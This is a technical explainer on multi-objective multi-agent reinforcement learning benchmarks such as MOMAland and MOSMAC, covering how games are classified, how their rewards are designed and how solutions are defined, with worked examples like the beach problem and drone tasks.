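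When the players share their points, the team ends with (5, 5) whichever colour player 1 starts with, because one of the players will fill the remaining place. The racks matter again when turns are scarce, for example when only player 1's turn and then player 2's are left. Player 1 should then leave the colour that player 2 can use, although that is the colour to take first when each player keeps their own points. With open racks (MOMMDP), player 1 can see which colour that is, and the team gets (5, 5). With hidden racks (MODec-POMDP), player 1 has to guess, and the team can expect (5, 2.5) or (2.5, 5).

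In the original game, the winner is the player whose lowest colour score is highest, whereas a utility function in MO-Ingenious takes only the player's own vector. An agent that maximises its lowest colour score in MO-Ingenious will therefore block an opponent only if this helps its own score. None of the four labels captures this difference, and a researcher who wants the original contest has to add a reward for winning.

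### The other games

The same questions sort most of the other games in MOMAland:

| Game | What each agent sees | Rewards | Class |
|---|---|---|---|
| MO-ItemGathering | the whole grid | own items or everyone's | MOSG or MOMMDP |
| MO-SameGame | the whole board | own points or everyone's | MOSG or MOMMDP |
| MO-Connect4 | the whole board | opposite for the two players | MOSG |
| MO-Breakthrough | the whole board | individual | MOSG |
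| CrazyRL (three drone tasks) | the positions of all drones and the target | the sum over all drones | MOMMDP |
| MO-PistonBall | the neighbouring pistons and the space above them | one component differs | MOPOSG |

In MO-ItemGathering, the example from the previous section, robots collect coloured items. Each robot receives a map of all items and robots, along with its own number. The observations therefore differ slightly between robots, but each one identifies the state.

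In MO-SameGame, players take turns removing groups of connected tiles of the same colour, and the tiles above fall to fill the gap. A group of n tiles is worth n² points, so two groups of three are worth 18 points separately and 36 if a player first joins them by removing the tiles between them. Joining them for a partner can be a good use of a turn when points are shared, but when points are individual, the same move lets an opponent score the 36 points. The default settings produce neither version. The *MO-SameGame* page of the Farama Foundation, which maintains MOMAland, gives the default number of agents as one, and this makes the game a multi-objective Markov decision process.

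In MO-Connect4, two players drop tokens into columns until one has four in a row. Besides winning, players can aim to win quickly and to have more tokens than the opponent in each column. The Farama Foundation's *MO-Connect4* page defines every reward component so that one player receives the negative of what the other receives, which is the opposite of a team reward.

MO-Breakthrough is not always purely competitive, even though only one player can win. Each player tries to get a piece to the opponent's home row and can capture pieces diagonally. According to the Farama Foundation's *MO-Breakthrough* page, the reward vector can also contain one component for pieces captured and another for pieces lost, both as fractions of the maximum number of pieces. On the standard board, each side has 16 pieces. If the players exchange one piece each, both gain 1/16 on the first component and lose 1/16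 on the second. Two players who care more about capturing pieces than keeping their own will both welcome the exchange.

One could also quibble about whether MO-Breakthrough has full observation. A quick win earns more than a slow one, so the number of moves made so far is part of the state. In MO-Connect4 a player can find this number by counting the tokens, but in MO-Breakthrough captured pieces leave the board, so the position no longer reveals it. A player who counts turns still knows the number, so the label MOSG does little harm, but an agent without memory may treat two states as the same when a win is worth more in one of them. Step limits cause the same small problem in any game that does not show agents the current step.

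In the CrazyRL tasks, drones try to stay close to a target and far from one another. The target stands still in Surround, moves in a straight line in Escort and flees from the drones in Catch. The software computes a vector for each drone from how much closer it came to the target and how far it is from the others, then gives every drone the sum of these vectors. This shared reward makes the tasks MOMMDPs. Felten and colleagues also list individual rewards as an option, which would make the tasks MOSGs. Escort's class also depends on whether the target's route varies between runs, because drones see where the target is but not where it is going. If the route is always the same, the target's position determines its next move. If the route varied, a drone would need to remember an earlier position to know the direction, and observation would be partial.

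In MO-PistonBall, a row of 20 pistons moves up and down to roll a ball to the edge of the window. All pistons receive the same reward for the ball's progress and the same penalty for each step that passes. Only the pistons under the ball also receive a local reward, equal to half the distance it moves. If the ball rolls 4 units over pistons 7 and 8, these two each receive a local reward of 2 and the other eighteen receive 0, so the rewards are individual. Felten and colleagues mention that a piston could profit from pushing the ball away if it bounces back for a second reward, though they have not seen this happen.

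### How turn-taking fits the definitions

Players take turns in all the board games above, whereas all players in a MOPOSG act at once by definition. The standard solution is to make the current player part of the state and give everyone else a single action that does nothing, so that each joint action consists of one real move and passes from the other players.

*Agent Environment Cycle Games* (Terry, Grammel and colleagues, 2020) calls this an inelegant way to describe chess and proposes a model in which agents act one at a time. It also proves that the two kinds of model are equivalent, so the choice between them does not affect a game's class. To convert a simultaneous game with N agents, the paper has each agent in turn lock in an action that the others cannot see. The environment then carries out all the actions together in step N + 1, as in a card game where players put down a card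 face down in turn and then turn them all over at the same time. In the commuting game, X could likewise choose an hour before Y without changing anything, as long as Y does not find out X's choice.

MOMAland supports both the turn-based and the simultaneous form. In its turn-based games, only the player whose turn it is chooses a move, and the list of legal moves is empty for everybody else. A researcher who rewrites such a game in the simultaneous form has to add passes for the waiting players, which affects both rewards and discounting. First, rewards can arrive while an agent is passing. The loser of MO-Connect4 receives −1 after the winner's move, and a learning program has to connect this with the loser's last move. Terry and colleagues therefore credit an action with everything the agent receives until its next turn. Second, if every turn counts as a step, a player in a two-player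 game discounts by γ² between one move and the next, so a γ of 0.99 becomes about 0.98 per move.

The code for a simultaneous game updates the agents one after another unless programmers go to considerable trouble to avoid it. If two robots step onto the same item, such code might always give it to the robot with the lower number. The game still belongs to the same class, but the robots are no longer interchangeable. Terry and colleagues developed their model after finding a bug in one popular game and a learning inefficiency in another, both caused by overlooking these sequential updates.

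### When the label depends on a setting

In MO-MultiWalker-Stability, three two-legged robots carry a long package to the right without dropping it. The objectives are to move the package forward and to keep it steady. Felten and colleagues label the game a MODec-POMDP. The game is clearly partially observable, because each walker receives 31 numbers about its own body, the ground nearby, its neighbours and the package, and some of these numbers contain random noise.

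Whether the walkers have a team reward is less clear. Felten and colleagues give a formula that computes a reward rᵢ for each walker and then mixes it with the average r̄ of all walkers:

local ratio × rᵢ + (1 − local ratio) × r̄

Suppose one walker falls and the run ends. The fallen walker's own reward is −110, the other two have −100 each, and the average is about −103.3. With a local ratio of 0, all three receive −103.3. With a local ratio of 0.5, the fallen walker receives about −106.7 and the others about −101.7. The game is therefore a MODec-POMDP only if the local ratio is 0, and a MOPOSG otherwise.

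The current software no longer has this parameter. The game builds on Multiwalker, a single-objective game from the PettingZoo library. According to the Farama Foundation's *Source code for pettingzoo.sisl.multiwalker.multiwalker*, version 8 replaced the local ratio with a setting called "shared_reward", which determines whether all walkers receive the average reward and is on by default. The default is presumably the same in the multi-objective version, because the Farama Foundation's *MO-MultiwalkerStability* page refers readers to PettingZoo for the settings. If it is, and if the software averages both components, the label is correct unless a user turns the setting off. Results from older versions need a separate check.

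MO-Beach is a safer choice for someone who needs a MODec-POMDP. Tourists move between sections of a beach and want a section that is neither crowded nor empty and has a good mix of people. According to the Farama Foundation, each tourist sees five numbers: their type, their section, the section's capacity, its current use, and the share of people there of the same type. In team mode, every tourist receives the total reward over all sections. In individual mode, tourists receive only the reward for their own section, which makes the game a MOPOSG.

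A multi-objective game stays in the same class when its agents weight the objectives differently. The example code in the Farama Foundation's *An API standard for multi-objective multi-agent reinforcement learning (MOMARL)* gives each of three walkers its own weights. If the walkers receive the same reward vectors, they still have a team reward. But once the software turns these vectors into weighted sums, each walker receives a different number. The resulting single-objective game is a partially observable stochastic game rather than a Dec-POMDP, so a method that relies on a common reward may fail on it.

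### When another player follows a script

MO-ItemGathering derives from a study with two players but only one agent in the formal sense. In *Tunable Dynamics in Agent-Based Simulation using Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, Källström and Heintz (2019) placed three red, three green and two yellow items on an eight-by-eight grid. One player learned, while the other followed a fixed program that always preferred red items. Because this program was fixed, the second player's behaviour was part of the transition function, like the falling tiles in MO-SameGame. Källström and Heintz therefore used a multi-objective Markov decision process, which models a single agent.

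Källström and Heintz were interested in an agent whose character a user could adjust after training. It had an objective for each of the three item colours and another for the items collected by the other player, which followed a script. The weight on this last objective could be positive or negative. With a weight of −20, the agent went for the red items to keep them from the scripted player, which still got slightly more of them. With a weight of +20, the agent left most of the red items alone. Källström and Heintz call these settings competitive and cooperative, but the terms describe only the agent's preferences, since the scripted player had no rewards and could not learn a new strategy when the agent changed its own.

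Any game becomes a single-agent problem in this way if all the other players are fixed. MO-Connect4 against a fixed program is a multi-objective Markov decision process if the program's moves depend only on the board. If they also depend on its memory of earlier moves, which the learner cannot see, the problem becomes a multi-objective POMDP. A fixed player can still be quite an effective opponent. The target in Catch moves away from the average position of the drones, but it follows a rule and so does not count as an agent. If it learned to escape, it would need its own reward, and Catch would become a MOSG.

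### When "cooperative" means a common goal

Rădulescu and colleagues call a setting cooperative only if all agents have the same reward function, competitive if a win for one agent is a loss for another, and mixed if the rewards are unrestricted. Many papers use "cooperative" more loosely for agents that work towards the same goal. In Pursuit, one of the games that Terry and colleagues examined, eight pursuers have to work together to surround evaders, but their rewards are individual. A pursuer receives 5 only if it contributes to a capture, and 0.01 whenever it touches an evader.

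The labels are similarly loose in the Farama Foundation's *All Environments*, a table that marks each game in MOMAland as cooperative, adversarial or either. It lists MO-PistonBall as cooperative, with a separate reward for each agent. A researcher who took "cooperative" to mean a team reward might train the pistons with a method for MODec-POMDPs and give it one piston's reward vector as if all the pistons shared it. The local reward would then depend on whether the ball was above that piston. The table also lists MO-ItemGathering as adversarial, although the robots have no reason to compete in its team mode.

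## Choosing or building a game whose objectives conflict

A game can belong to any of these classes and still contain no trade-off. When the two item-collecting robots shared a reward and had one move left, they could obtain (1, 1), which dominated the alternatives, so they did not have to choose between red and green. Two objectives conflict if, beyond some point, a gain on one requires a loss on the other, in which case the Pareto front has more than one point. Researchers have to check for this conflict when they choose a game and design it in when they build one.

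### Why researchers use games

Felten and colleagues argue that most complex problems of social relevance, such as electricity grids, traffic and taxation, involve several decision-makers and several objectives. But their own experiments use tourists on a beach, robots on a grid and walkers carrying a package.

The main reason is that learning by trial takes a great many trials. To find one range of trade-offs for the walkers, Felten and colleagues trained them for 500,000 steps under each of 20 sets of weights, and ran the whole experiment ten times to average out luck. The total was 100 million steps, more than anyone could run with real robots and a real package.

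To compare results, researchers also need to train their algorithms in the same environment. In much of machine learning they can share a fixed dataset, but a reinforcement learner produces its own data by acting in an environment. They need to share the environment's code as well as its definition, because if two groups each write a program from the definition in a paper, small differences between the programs can substantially change how well an algorithm learns.

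A researcher can also change the number of agents or objectives in a game without changing the other. MO-ItemGathering has no upper limit on robots or colours, and MO-Ingenious allows two to six players and two to six colours. Researchers can increase each number in turn to test whether an algorithm struggles with many agents or with many objectives.

Finally, people can often see whether the agents have learned to act according to their weights. Drones in Surround should fly in a tight formation if closeness to the target has a high weight, and spread out if distance from one another does. In MO-Connect4, an agent with high weights on the left-hand columns should drop its tokens there. If it doesn't, something has gone wrong in training, even if the scores are good.

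### What the available games lack

For most of the games in MOMAland, nobody knows the true Pareto front. A researcher can show that one algorithm found better trade-offs than another, but both may have missed the same part of the front. In the neighbouring field of multi-objective search, where a planner looks for good routes through a known graph, Peer, Hernandez and colleagues (2026) supply a set of problems with their exact Pareto-optimal solutions in *Bridging the Evaluation Gap*. They also found that the road networks long used by default in the field have highly correlated objectives, so they cannot represent the variety of shapes that a Pareto front can take. MO-RouteChoice may have a similar weakness when its tolls depend on traffic, because a crowded road is then both slow and expensive.

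Most of the games also have little randomness. Felten and colleagues mark only one of their thirteen games, Catch, as having random transitions, though MO-Ingenious arguably belongs there too, since its players draw random tiles. Several others start from a random position but are deterministic afterwards. Without randomness, a team can learn one fixed sequence of moves and ignore what is happening around it. *MOSMAC* (Geng, Pateria and colleagues, 2025) cites evidence of this from the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge (SMAC), a popular set of combat tasks, most of which agents could solve knowing only the current step number and which unit they were. If neither the game nor the agents' choices are random, every run also has the same outcome, so the game can't be used to study the difference between SER and ESR.

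A third complaint is that many objectives are artificial. *MPE*, a set of games in which agents are dots moving on a plane, originally had a single reward for the task. *Achieving Equilibrium under Utility Heterogeneity* adds a second objective for the energy that agents use to move and communicate, and Xia and Herrmann add energy use as an objective in four cooperative games of this kind. The dots use no real energy, so nobody cares about this trade-off. The conflict is also guaranteed in advance, because moving uses energy and standing still is optimal for a user who cares only about energy.

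A game with an artificial conflict between objectives can test whether an algorithm finds a range of trade-offs, provided the conflict is hard enough. But we learn very little from it about how grid operators or drivers would fare. Felten and colleagues themselves ask for contributions based on industrial problems, especially ones with randomness.

### Splitting an existing reward

Many single-objective games have a reward that a designer put together from several parts. The simplest way to make such a game multi-objective is to return the parts separately. Felten and colleagues did this with the row of pistons in MO-PistonBall. Let Δx be the distance that the ball moves towards the wall in one step, and D its distance from the wall at the start. Each piston then receives three numbers:

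- progress: 100 × Δx / D
- local reward: Δx / 2 if the piston is under the ball, otherwise 0
- time: −0.1 for every step until the ball reaches the wall

If the ball starts 500 units from the wall and moves 5 units, a piston under the ball receives (1, 2.5, −0.1), and the other pistons each receive (1, 0, −0.1).

This method does not change the rules of the game, and a weighted sum with the designer's original weights gives back the original reward, so an algorithm can be checked against earlier single-objective results. But the parts of the reward may not conflict. In MO-PistonBall, the progress rewards add up to 100 in every run in which the ball reaches the wall, while the time penalty is about −10 if this takes 100 steps and about −20 if it takes 200. A team that wants the ball at the wall therefore has no reason to prefer the slower run, whatever weights it gives progress and time. Designers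 often put several terms into a reward because they all encourage the same behaviour, and splitting such a reward produces a vector without a trade-off. In MO-PistonBall, a conflict could come from the local reward if a piston gained by pushing the ball back, but nobody has yet observed this.

The table of games in the Farama Foundation's documentation lists the objectives of MO-PistonBall as one reward per agent, but the paper describes the three components above. It is therefore worth checking the length of the reward vector that the software returns before training.

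### Adding an objective

A designer can instead add something that the original game ignored. In MO-MultiWalker-Stability, the original reward for a walker that has not fallen is

c × Δx − 5 × Δθ(head),

where Δx is how far the package has moved to the right, Δθ(head) is the change in the angle of the walker's head, and c is a constant. The second objective replaces this expression with a term based on the change in the angle of the package. Walking faster shakes the package more, so the two conflict. A user who cares only about stability should keep the walkers still.

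The penalties for accidents are the same in both components. If the package falls, for example, each component is −100. The two objectives therefore conflict only over how fast to walk. Because the penalty for a fall is so large, most of the difference between two partly trained teams will probably come from how often they fall, and the conflict becomes visible only once the walkers can stay on their feet.

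MO-Breakthrough adds up to three objectives to winning, for a reward vector of

(win, speed of the win, pieces captured, −pieces lost).

Winning and winning quickly are different goals when a fast attack is risky. A user who values speed may accept more defeats in return for quicker victories. Capturing pieces can also conflict with speed, because it takes turns that a player could have spent advancing.

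In MO-Connect4, the column objectives conflict more directly. A player adds one token to one column each turn, so a token placed on the left cannot also count on the right. Felten and colleagues point out that this makes the resulting strategies relatively easy to validate.

### Using scores that the rules already keep

Some games keep several scores and combine them only at the end. In Ingenious, a player's final score is the lowest of their colour scores, min(s₁, …, s₆). MO-Ingenious omits this step and keeps the colour scores as separate objectives. Players of the original game already have to balance these scores, so the objectives are not artificial. The original rule also provides a non-linear utility function. MO-SameGame can likewise count the points for each colour separately.

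The conflict in such games comes from scarcity. MO-GemMining shows how easily it can disappear. If a mine has w workers, the chance of finding a gem of a given type is

x × b^(w − 1),

where x is the base probability for that type and mine, and b is a bonus for working together, 1.03 by default. Suppose that a village has one van with three workers. One mine has base probabilities of 0.4 for rubies and 0.1 for emeralds, and another has 0.1 and 0.4. The company can expect (0.42, 0.11) from the first mine or (0.11, 0.42) from the second, so it faces a trade-off.

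Adding a second village with an equally large van that can reach both mines removes the trade-off. Sending one van to each mine yields (0.53, 0.53), which is better in both objectives than sending both vans to the ruby mine (0.46, 0.12) or both to the emerald mine (0.12, 0.46), because the bonus for three extra workers is small. By default, MO-GemMining has three more mines than villages, so some mines always stay empty and the company has to decide which ones. Anyone who changes these numbers should check that the objectives still conflict.

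### The beach problem worked by hand

MO-Beach is small enough to find the best outcomes with a pocket calculator. Tourists of two types, A and B, are spread over several sections of a beach. At each step, they stay where they are or move to a neighbouring section. If a section has x tourists, of whom A are of one type and B of the other, its rewards are

- capacity: x · exp(−x/ψ)
- mixture: min(A, B) / (A + B)

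The capacity reward is highest when x equals ψ, the section's capacity, and falls towards zero as the section gets crowded. The mixture reward is highest, at 0.5, when both types are equally common.

Felten and colleagues use a version with 35 tourists of type A, 15 of type B, five sections and ψ = 3. The beach has room for only 15 people, so 50 tourists cannot all have a pleasant day. The best way to raise the team reward, the total over all sections, is to overcrowd one section. Suppose four sections each have two As and one B, and the other 38 tourists are in the fifth. Each quiet section then has a capacity reward of 3 · exp(−1) ≈ 1.10, and the crowded one has practically zero, for a total of 4.41. The mixture reward is 1/3 in each quiet section and 11/38 ≈ 0.29 in the crowded one, which has 27 As and 11 Bs, for a total of 1.62.

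The following table compares this with some alternatives:

| Arrangement | Capacity | Mixture |
|---|---|---|
| four sections of 2A + 1B, 38 tourists in the fifth | 4.41 | 1.62 |
| four sections of 2A + 2B, 34 tourists in the fifth | 4.22 | 2.21 |
| four sections of 1A + 1B, 42 tourists in the fifth | 4.11 | 2.26 |
| ten tourists in every section (7A + 3B) | 1.78 | 1.50 |

The highest possible capacity total is 4.41 and the highest possible mixture total is 2.26, so the top and third rows are the two ends of the Pareto front. Moving from the arrangement with the highest capacity total to the one with the highest mixture total lowers the capacity reward by 7% and raises the mixture reward by 39%. The arrangement with 2A + 2B lies between them and is the best of the four for a user who weights both objectives equally. Putting ten tourists in every section is worse than the other three arrangements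 on both objectives.

The last row also shows that moving from ten per section to any other arrangement improves both objectives. A researcher who sampled poor policies and correlated their rewards might therefore conclude that capacity and mixture do not conflict. A safer test is to optimise each objective separately and measure how much of the other is lost.

The conflict depends on ψ being odd. A section with three people cannot be evenly mixed, so no section can have the highest possible reward on both objectives. If ψ were 4, a section with 2A + 2B would be ideal on both, and the objectives would conflict only over the composition of the crowded section. The unequal numbers of As and Bs also help prevent trivial solutions.

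Under a team reward, only the numbers of As and Bs in each section matter. There are about 319 million ways to distribute them, few enough for a computer to check every one. A researcher could therefore compute this game's true front, assuming the tourists have enough steps to reach any arrangement.

The team reward adds up the values of the sections, regardless of how many tourists are in each. In the arrangement with the highest capacity total, 12 tourists are in sections worth 1.10 each and 38 are in one worth almost nothing, so the average tourist's section is worth 0.26. With ten tourists in every section, each tourist's section is worth 0.36. The average for mixture is 0.30 in both cases. If the aim is to please tourists, the last row of the table is therefore better than the first, although the first is better by the team reward.

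With individual rewards, the tourists may well end up with ten in each section. Suppose that one step is left, everyone weights the objectives equally, and each section has 7A + 3B. A tourist who moves becomes the eleventh person in the new section, and their capacity reward falls from 0.36 to 0.28. A tourist of type B gains 0.06 on mixture by moving, which is less than the loss on capacity, and one of type A loses on both. Nobody has a reason to move, so ten per section is a Nash equilibrium.

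The software's default version is larger. According to the Farama Foundation's *MO-Beach* page, it has 100 tourists, six sections and a capacity of 7. The highest reward listed, 12.88, is the capacity total with seven tourists in each of five sections and 65 in the sixth. The page gives the default number of steps as 100 in one place and 1 in another, so users should set it themselves. With a single step, tourists can move at most one section, so much of the front may be unreachable.

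### Design faults and how people repaired them

The original beach problem gave rewards after every step. Tourists who kept the arrangement with reward (4.41, 1.62) for ten steps would collect (44.1, 16.2) without discounting. They could also switch between arrangements during an episode, which created new points on the Pareto front. The front therefore depended on the length of the episode, and results for different lengths were not comparable. Felten and colleagues changed the game to give rewards only after the last step. With a discount factor below 1, a longer episode still shrinks all values, but by the same factor for both objectives.

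The revised version also changes the mixture reward. The original divided a section's mixture reward by the number of sections, so an evenly mixed section on a beach with five sections was worth 0.1 instead of 0.5. The mixture reward was therefore a weak signal for a tourist with individual rewards. Because of this change, older results for this objective are on a different scale.

The drone tasks had a different problem. Felten and colleagues found that rewarding drones with the negative of their distance to the target, the obvious way to make them minimise it, could harm learning when they trained with PPO. One plausible reason is that a run ends when drones crash. If every step brings a penalty, a drone far from the target can reduce its total penalty by crashing early.

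The repaired version rewards progress instead. A drone receives its previous squared distance to the target minus its new one. If it moves from 4 units away to 3, it receives 16 − 9 = 7, and if it then moves to 2, it receives 9 − 4 = 5. If the target stands still, the rewards add up to the squared distance at the start minus the squared distance at the end, which is 12 here. Hovering or flying back and forth therefore adds zero to the total.

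This repair is imperfect for moving targets because the formula measures both distances from where the target was before it moved. If a drone 2 units behind the target in Catch advances by 1, it receives 4 − 1 = 3. If the target then flees by 1, the drone can receive another 3 in the next step. It could keep collecting this reward without ever getting closer.

The other objective, distance between the drones, still has the fault that the beach problem used to have. Each drone receives its average squared distance to the others at every step. Two drones that stay 2 units apart each earn 4 per step, or 400 in 100 steps and 800 in 200, while the total for approaching a fixed target doesn't grow with time. So the same weights favour spreading out more strongly in longer episodes. Anyone who compares results from the drone tasks should check that the step limits match.

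### The MOMAland library

Felten and colleagues released MOMAland in 2024 as the first public collection of multi-objective games for several learning agents with a common interface. Its thirteen games cover all the classes in the survey by Rădulescu and colleagues except the two kinds of multi-objective Bayesian game.

The interface is almost the same as in PettingZoo, the library for single-objective games with several agents. A program resets the game and receives an observation for each agent. In the simultaneous form, it then passes in one action per agent and gets back their new observations, their rewards and whether the run has ended, repeating this until it has. The only major difference is that each reward is a vector, so a researcher who has PettingZoo code has little to change.

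MOMAland also includes wrappers, small programs that run between the game and the learning algorithm and change one aspect of the game. One wrapper rescales a chosen component of the reward, which is useful when one objective is in the hundreds and another is below 1. Others turn the reward vectors into weighted sums or merge all agents into one, so that methods for single-objective or single-agent problems can run on the games.

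Every game's name ends in a version number, such as "v0", which the Farama Foundation promises to raise whenever a change might affect learning results. It is still wise to report the library version and all settings, since options can change a game a great deal.

The library is still used and maintained. According to the Farama Foundation's *Release Notes* (2026), the paper's version dates from June 2024. Version 0.2.0, from October 2025, added optional randomness to MO-ItemGathering, which partly addresses one of the complaints above. Version 0.3.0, released on November 3, 2026, added no new games and mainly made the library work with current versions of Python.

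It also fixed an error in the simultaneous form of three games, MO-GemMining, MO-ItemGathering and MO-RouteChoice. After each step, a game returns one signal for whether the run has reached a natural end and another for whether it has run out of time, and these three games returned the two signals in the wrong order. Many learning algorithms treat the signals differently, because only a run that was cut short could have earned more rewards. Older results for these games may therefore not be comparable with new ones if the algorithm used these signals.

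### MOSMAC: fighting, moving and staying alive

MOSMAC takes place in the strategy game StarCraft II. Each agent controls one unit, such as a tank, and sees only its surroundings. The team has to reach a target position that enemy units are guarding. All agents share one reward vector, so the game is a MODec-POMDP. It has up to three objectives, each summed over all units in the team:

- combat: damage dealt to enemies, plus a bonus for defeating them
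- safety: minus the damage taken, with a further penalty for each unit lost
- navigation: the reduction in distance to the target

*Benchmarking MARL on Long Horizon Sequential Multi-Objective Tasks* (Geng, Pateria and colleagues, 2024) describes the first version of MOSMAC, which had only two objectives, combat and navigation. This version combined them using a weight α, as α × combat + (1 − α) × navigation. The 2025 version added safety. MOSMAC thus uses two of the methods above, taking combat and safety from rewards in existing StarCraft tasks and adding navigation as a new objective.

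The short tasks put 3, 4, 8 or 12 tanks against an equal number of enemy tanks on a 32 by 32 map. The target appears at a random place in the central area, so a team cannot memorise its moves. The long tasks use a 128 by 128 map, where four tanks have to pass through a series of targets and may meet one group of four enemies on the way. Some versions have flat ground, and others have cliffs and ramps. A short task lasts at most 50 or 100 steps and a long one at most 500.

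Geng and colleagues tested nine learning algorithms, giving each objective the same weight. In IQL, IA2C and IPPO, every agent learns separately. The other six use centralised training with decentralised execution, in which agents share information while learning but act on their own observations afterwards. Training took between 2 and 50 million steps. The table shows the percentage of games that the teams won in some of the tasks, and only the third column includes the safety objective:

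| | 4 tanks | 12 tanks | 12 tanks, with safety | Long, flat | Long, uneven |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **QMIX** | 96.7 | 88.3 | 11.7 | 5.1 | 0.7 |
| **VDN** | 95.0 | 82.5 | 88.2 | 0 | 0 |
| **IPPO** | 97.1 | 22.4 | 73.3 | 0.2 | 1.4 |
| **IA2C** | 95.2 | 4.6 | 83.3 | 0 | 0.1 |
| **IQL** | 76.0 | 9.0 | 0 | 0.1 | 0 |
| **MAPPO** | 1.3 | 0 | 64.0 | 0 | 0 |
| **MAA2C** | 0 | 0 | 98.0 | 0 | 0 |
| **MADDPG** | 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
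| **COMA** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Geng and colleagues emphasise that separate learning often beat centralised training, contrary to what researchers usually expect in cooperative tasks. With four tanks, IPPO and IA2C won over 95% of their games, while their centralised counterparts, MAPPO and MAA2C, won almost none. But the results with safety as an added objective do not fit this conclusion. MAA2C rose from 0% to 98% and overtook IA2C, while QMIX fell from 88% to 12%. Adding one objective to the same battle reversed much of the ranking, which is a good reason to test algorithms on more than one set of objectives and not to read too much into the results from any single set.

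No algorithm could handle the long tasks, and the best completion rate was 5%. A single failure ruins the whole run, but small risks alone don't explain such a low rate, since a team that completed each of seven targets with a probability of 0.97 would still finish about 80% of the time. Geng and colleagues mainly blame an imbalance in the agents' experience. For most of a long run, the agents receive rewards only for navigation, and combat comes late and makes up a small part. The tasks also became harder with more targets when there were no enemies, so combat cannot be the only difficulty.

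The objectives may conflict only weakly, because the enemies guard the target and fighting them is often part of getting there. In the task with 12 tanks, Geng and colleagues trained QMIX with five different pairs of weights for combat and navigation. It won far fewer games when all the weight was on one objective, and did better with a high weight on navigation and a low one on combat. They also measured hypervolume, the volume of objective space that a set of solutions dominates. It was 19,789 with equal weights alone and 19,801 with all five pairs, a gain of less than 0.1%. One would expect a larger gain if the objectives conflicted strongly, but a distant reference point could also make the gain look small, so the result does not prove that the conflict is weak.

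Teams also receive a reward for winning, which is added to the weighted sum whatever the weights are. Winning is therefore an objective that does not appear in the vector, and agents still have a reason to fight when a user sets the weight on combat to zero.

During development, Geng and colleagues also tried the safety and navigation objectives without combat, but the agents received too little reward to learn effectively. They kept the option in the software but recommend it only for specialised research. Two objectives can therefore conflict in principle and still make a poor game if agents rarely come across the rewarded behaviour.

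### Other games from 2025 and 2026

Xia and Herrmann name MOMAland and MOSMAC as the field's standardised benchmarks, but many researchers still adapt games for their own papers. *Learning Coordinated Preference for Multi-Objective Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) introduces several. In its version of Predator-Prey, agents chase two moving prey among obstacles, with one objective for progress towards each prey and a third for safety. Another game, set at a four-way road intersection without traffic lights, has runs of up to 2,400 steps and is closer to a practical problem than most games in MOMAland.

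The paper also makes some of the original SMAC battles multi-objective, with damage dealt and health lost as separate rewards. The enemies in these battles have a difficulty level of 5, compared with 7 in MOSMAC, and the maps and objectives also differ, so win rates on the two are not comparable. The name "Spread" is also ambiguous. In this paper it refers to a game in which two agents have to cover two landmarks, while in *Achieving Equilibrium under Utility Heterogeneity* it refers to a game with energy use as its second objective. Two papers can therefore both report results on Spread without using the same game, a problem that shared libraries were meant to solve.

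## Deciding what counts as a solution

A game's formal class covers only what agents observe and which rewards they receive, so researchers still have to decide which joint policies would solve the game. Rădulescu and colleagues give the example of friends who let software agents pick a holiday they will take together. The friends agree on four objectives: low cost, a hotel close to the beach, many hours of sun, and many museums nearby. Because they share the holiday, everyone receives the same reward vector. If the friends all weigh the objectives the same way, the agents only have to find the best holiday. But the agents are in conflict if one friend prefers sun and another prefers museums, even though the game and its class are the same.

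### Whose utility counts

The survey by Rădulescu and colleagues therefore sorts problems by utility as well as by reward. With team utility, one utility function applies to all agents. With individual utility, each agent pursues its own. With social choice, somebody outside the game, such as a government, wants an outcome that is good for the group and combines the agents' utilities into a measure of social welfare. This gives six combinations, five of which the survey considers realistic:

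| | Team utility | Individual utility | Social choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Team reward** | a football team | players on a quest in an online game | planning road maintenance |
| **Individual rewards** | (not realistic) | producers selling on an open market | an auction |

Members of a football team, or robots owned by one company, agree on which of two outcomes is better, so the solution is the joint policy with the highest utility, as it would be for a single agent.

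In the online game, a quest brings every player in the group the same expected amounts of experience, money and equipment. One player may need equipment and another money, so they prefer different quests. They can look for a joint policy that nobody wants to abandon, or they can negotiate a deal. A deal may be better for all of them than any stable policy, but only if it is binding.

A road authority has to balance the cost of maintenance against traffic delays, and the firms doing the work have their own interests. The authority can use what economists call mechanism design, setting payments so that no firm gains by lying about its preferences. Once the firms report truthfully, planning becomes a cooperative problem. But mechanism design usually requires near-optimal plans and exact statements of preferences, and many people cannot state their preferences exactly.

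Producers on an open market may all value goods at the same market prices, but they still have individual utilities because each wants a high income for itself. In an auction, the organiser may care about the quality of the winning bids and whether the payments are fair to the bidders.

The same reasoning explains why the cell for individual rewards with a team utility is empty. Two commuters with identical weights can still disagree about who should pay for the taxi, because the same utility function can give different utilities when applied to different reward vectors. If one company employed both commuters and cared only about their total cost and time, it could give each of them the sum of their reward vectors as a team reward.

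### One run or the average of many

A utility function needs a vector to work on, and when outcomes are random there are two candidates. Let ρᵢ be agent i's return in a single run, that is, its discounted sum of reward vectors. The two criteria are:

- scalarised expected returns (SER): uᵢ(E[ρᵢ | π])
- expected scalarised returns (ESR): E[uᵢ(ρᵢ) | π]

SER takes the average outcome first and then its utility. ESR takes the utility of each outcome first and then the average.

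Suppose a joint policy leads to (4, 0) or (0, 4) with equal chance, and the user's utility is u(x, y) = xy, so that one objective is worthless without the other. The average outcome is (2, 2), so the policy is worth 4 under SER. Each possible outcome has utility 0, so the policy is worth 0 under ESR. For a user who likes extremes, with u(x, y) = x² + y², the policy is worth more under ESR (16) than under SER (8).

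If the utility is linear, the criteria always agree. For a vector of weights w, the utility of the average is w · E[ρ]. This equals E[w · ρ], the average of the utilities, because expectations can be taken term by term. With weights of 0.5, the policy in the example has a utility of 2 under both criteria.

SER is appropriate when a policy runs many times and the user cares about the average, and ESR when each run matters on its own. Rădulescu and colleagues give SER the example of a commuter who has a monthly travel budget and needs to be on time on at least 75% of days. ESR is appropriate for a commuter who must never be late.

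Papers do not all use the term ESR for the same quantity. Lin and colleagues use it for the result of applying the utility function to the reward at each step and adding up the values. With a non-linear utility, this sum generally differs from the utility of the whole return, as it did for the agent with the ideal point of (3, 3).

### Coverage sets for a team

A team needs only one best joint policy if its utility function is known. Otherwise, it needs a coverage set, which contains a best joint policy for every utility function the user might have. How large this set must be depends on what one assumes.

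The weakest common assumption is that more of each objective is never worse. The relevant set is then the Pareto set, which contains every joint policy whose value vector no other joint policy's vector dominates. These vectors form the Pareto front. A Pareto coverage set needs only one policy for each vector on the front.

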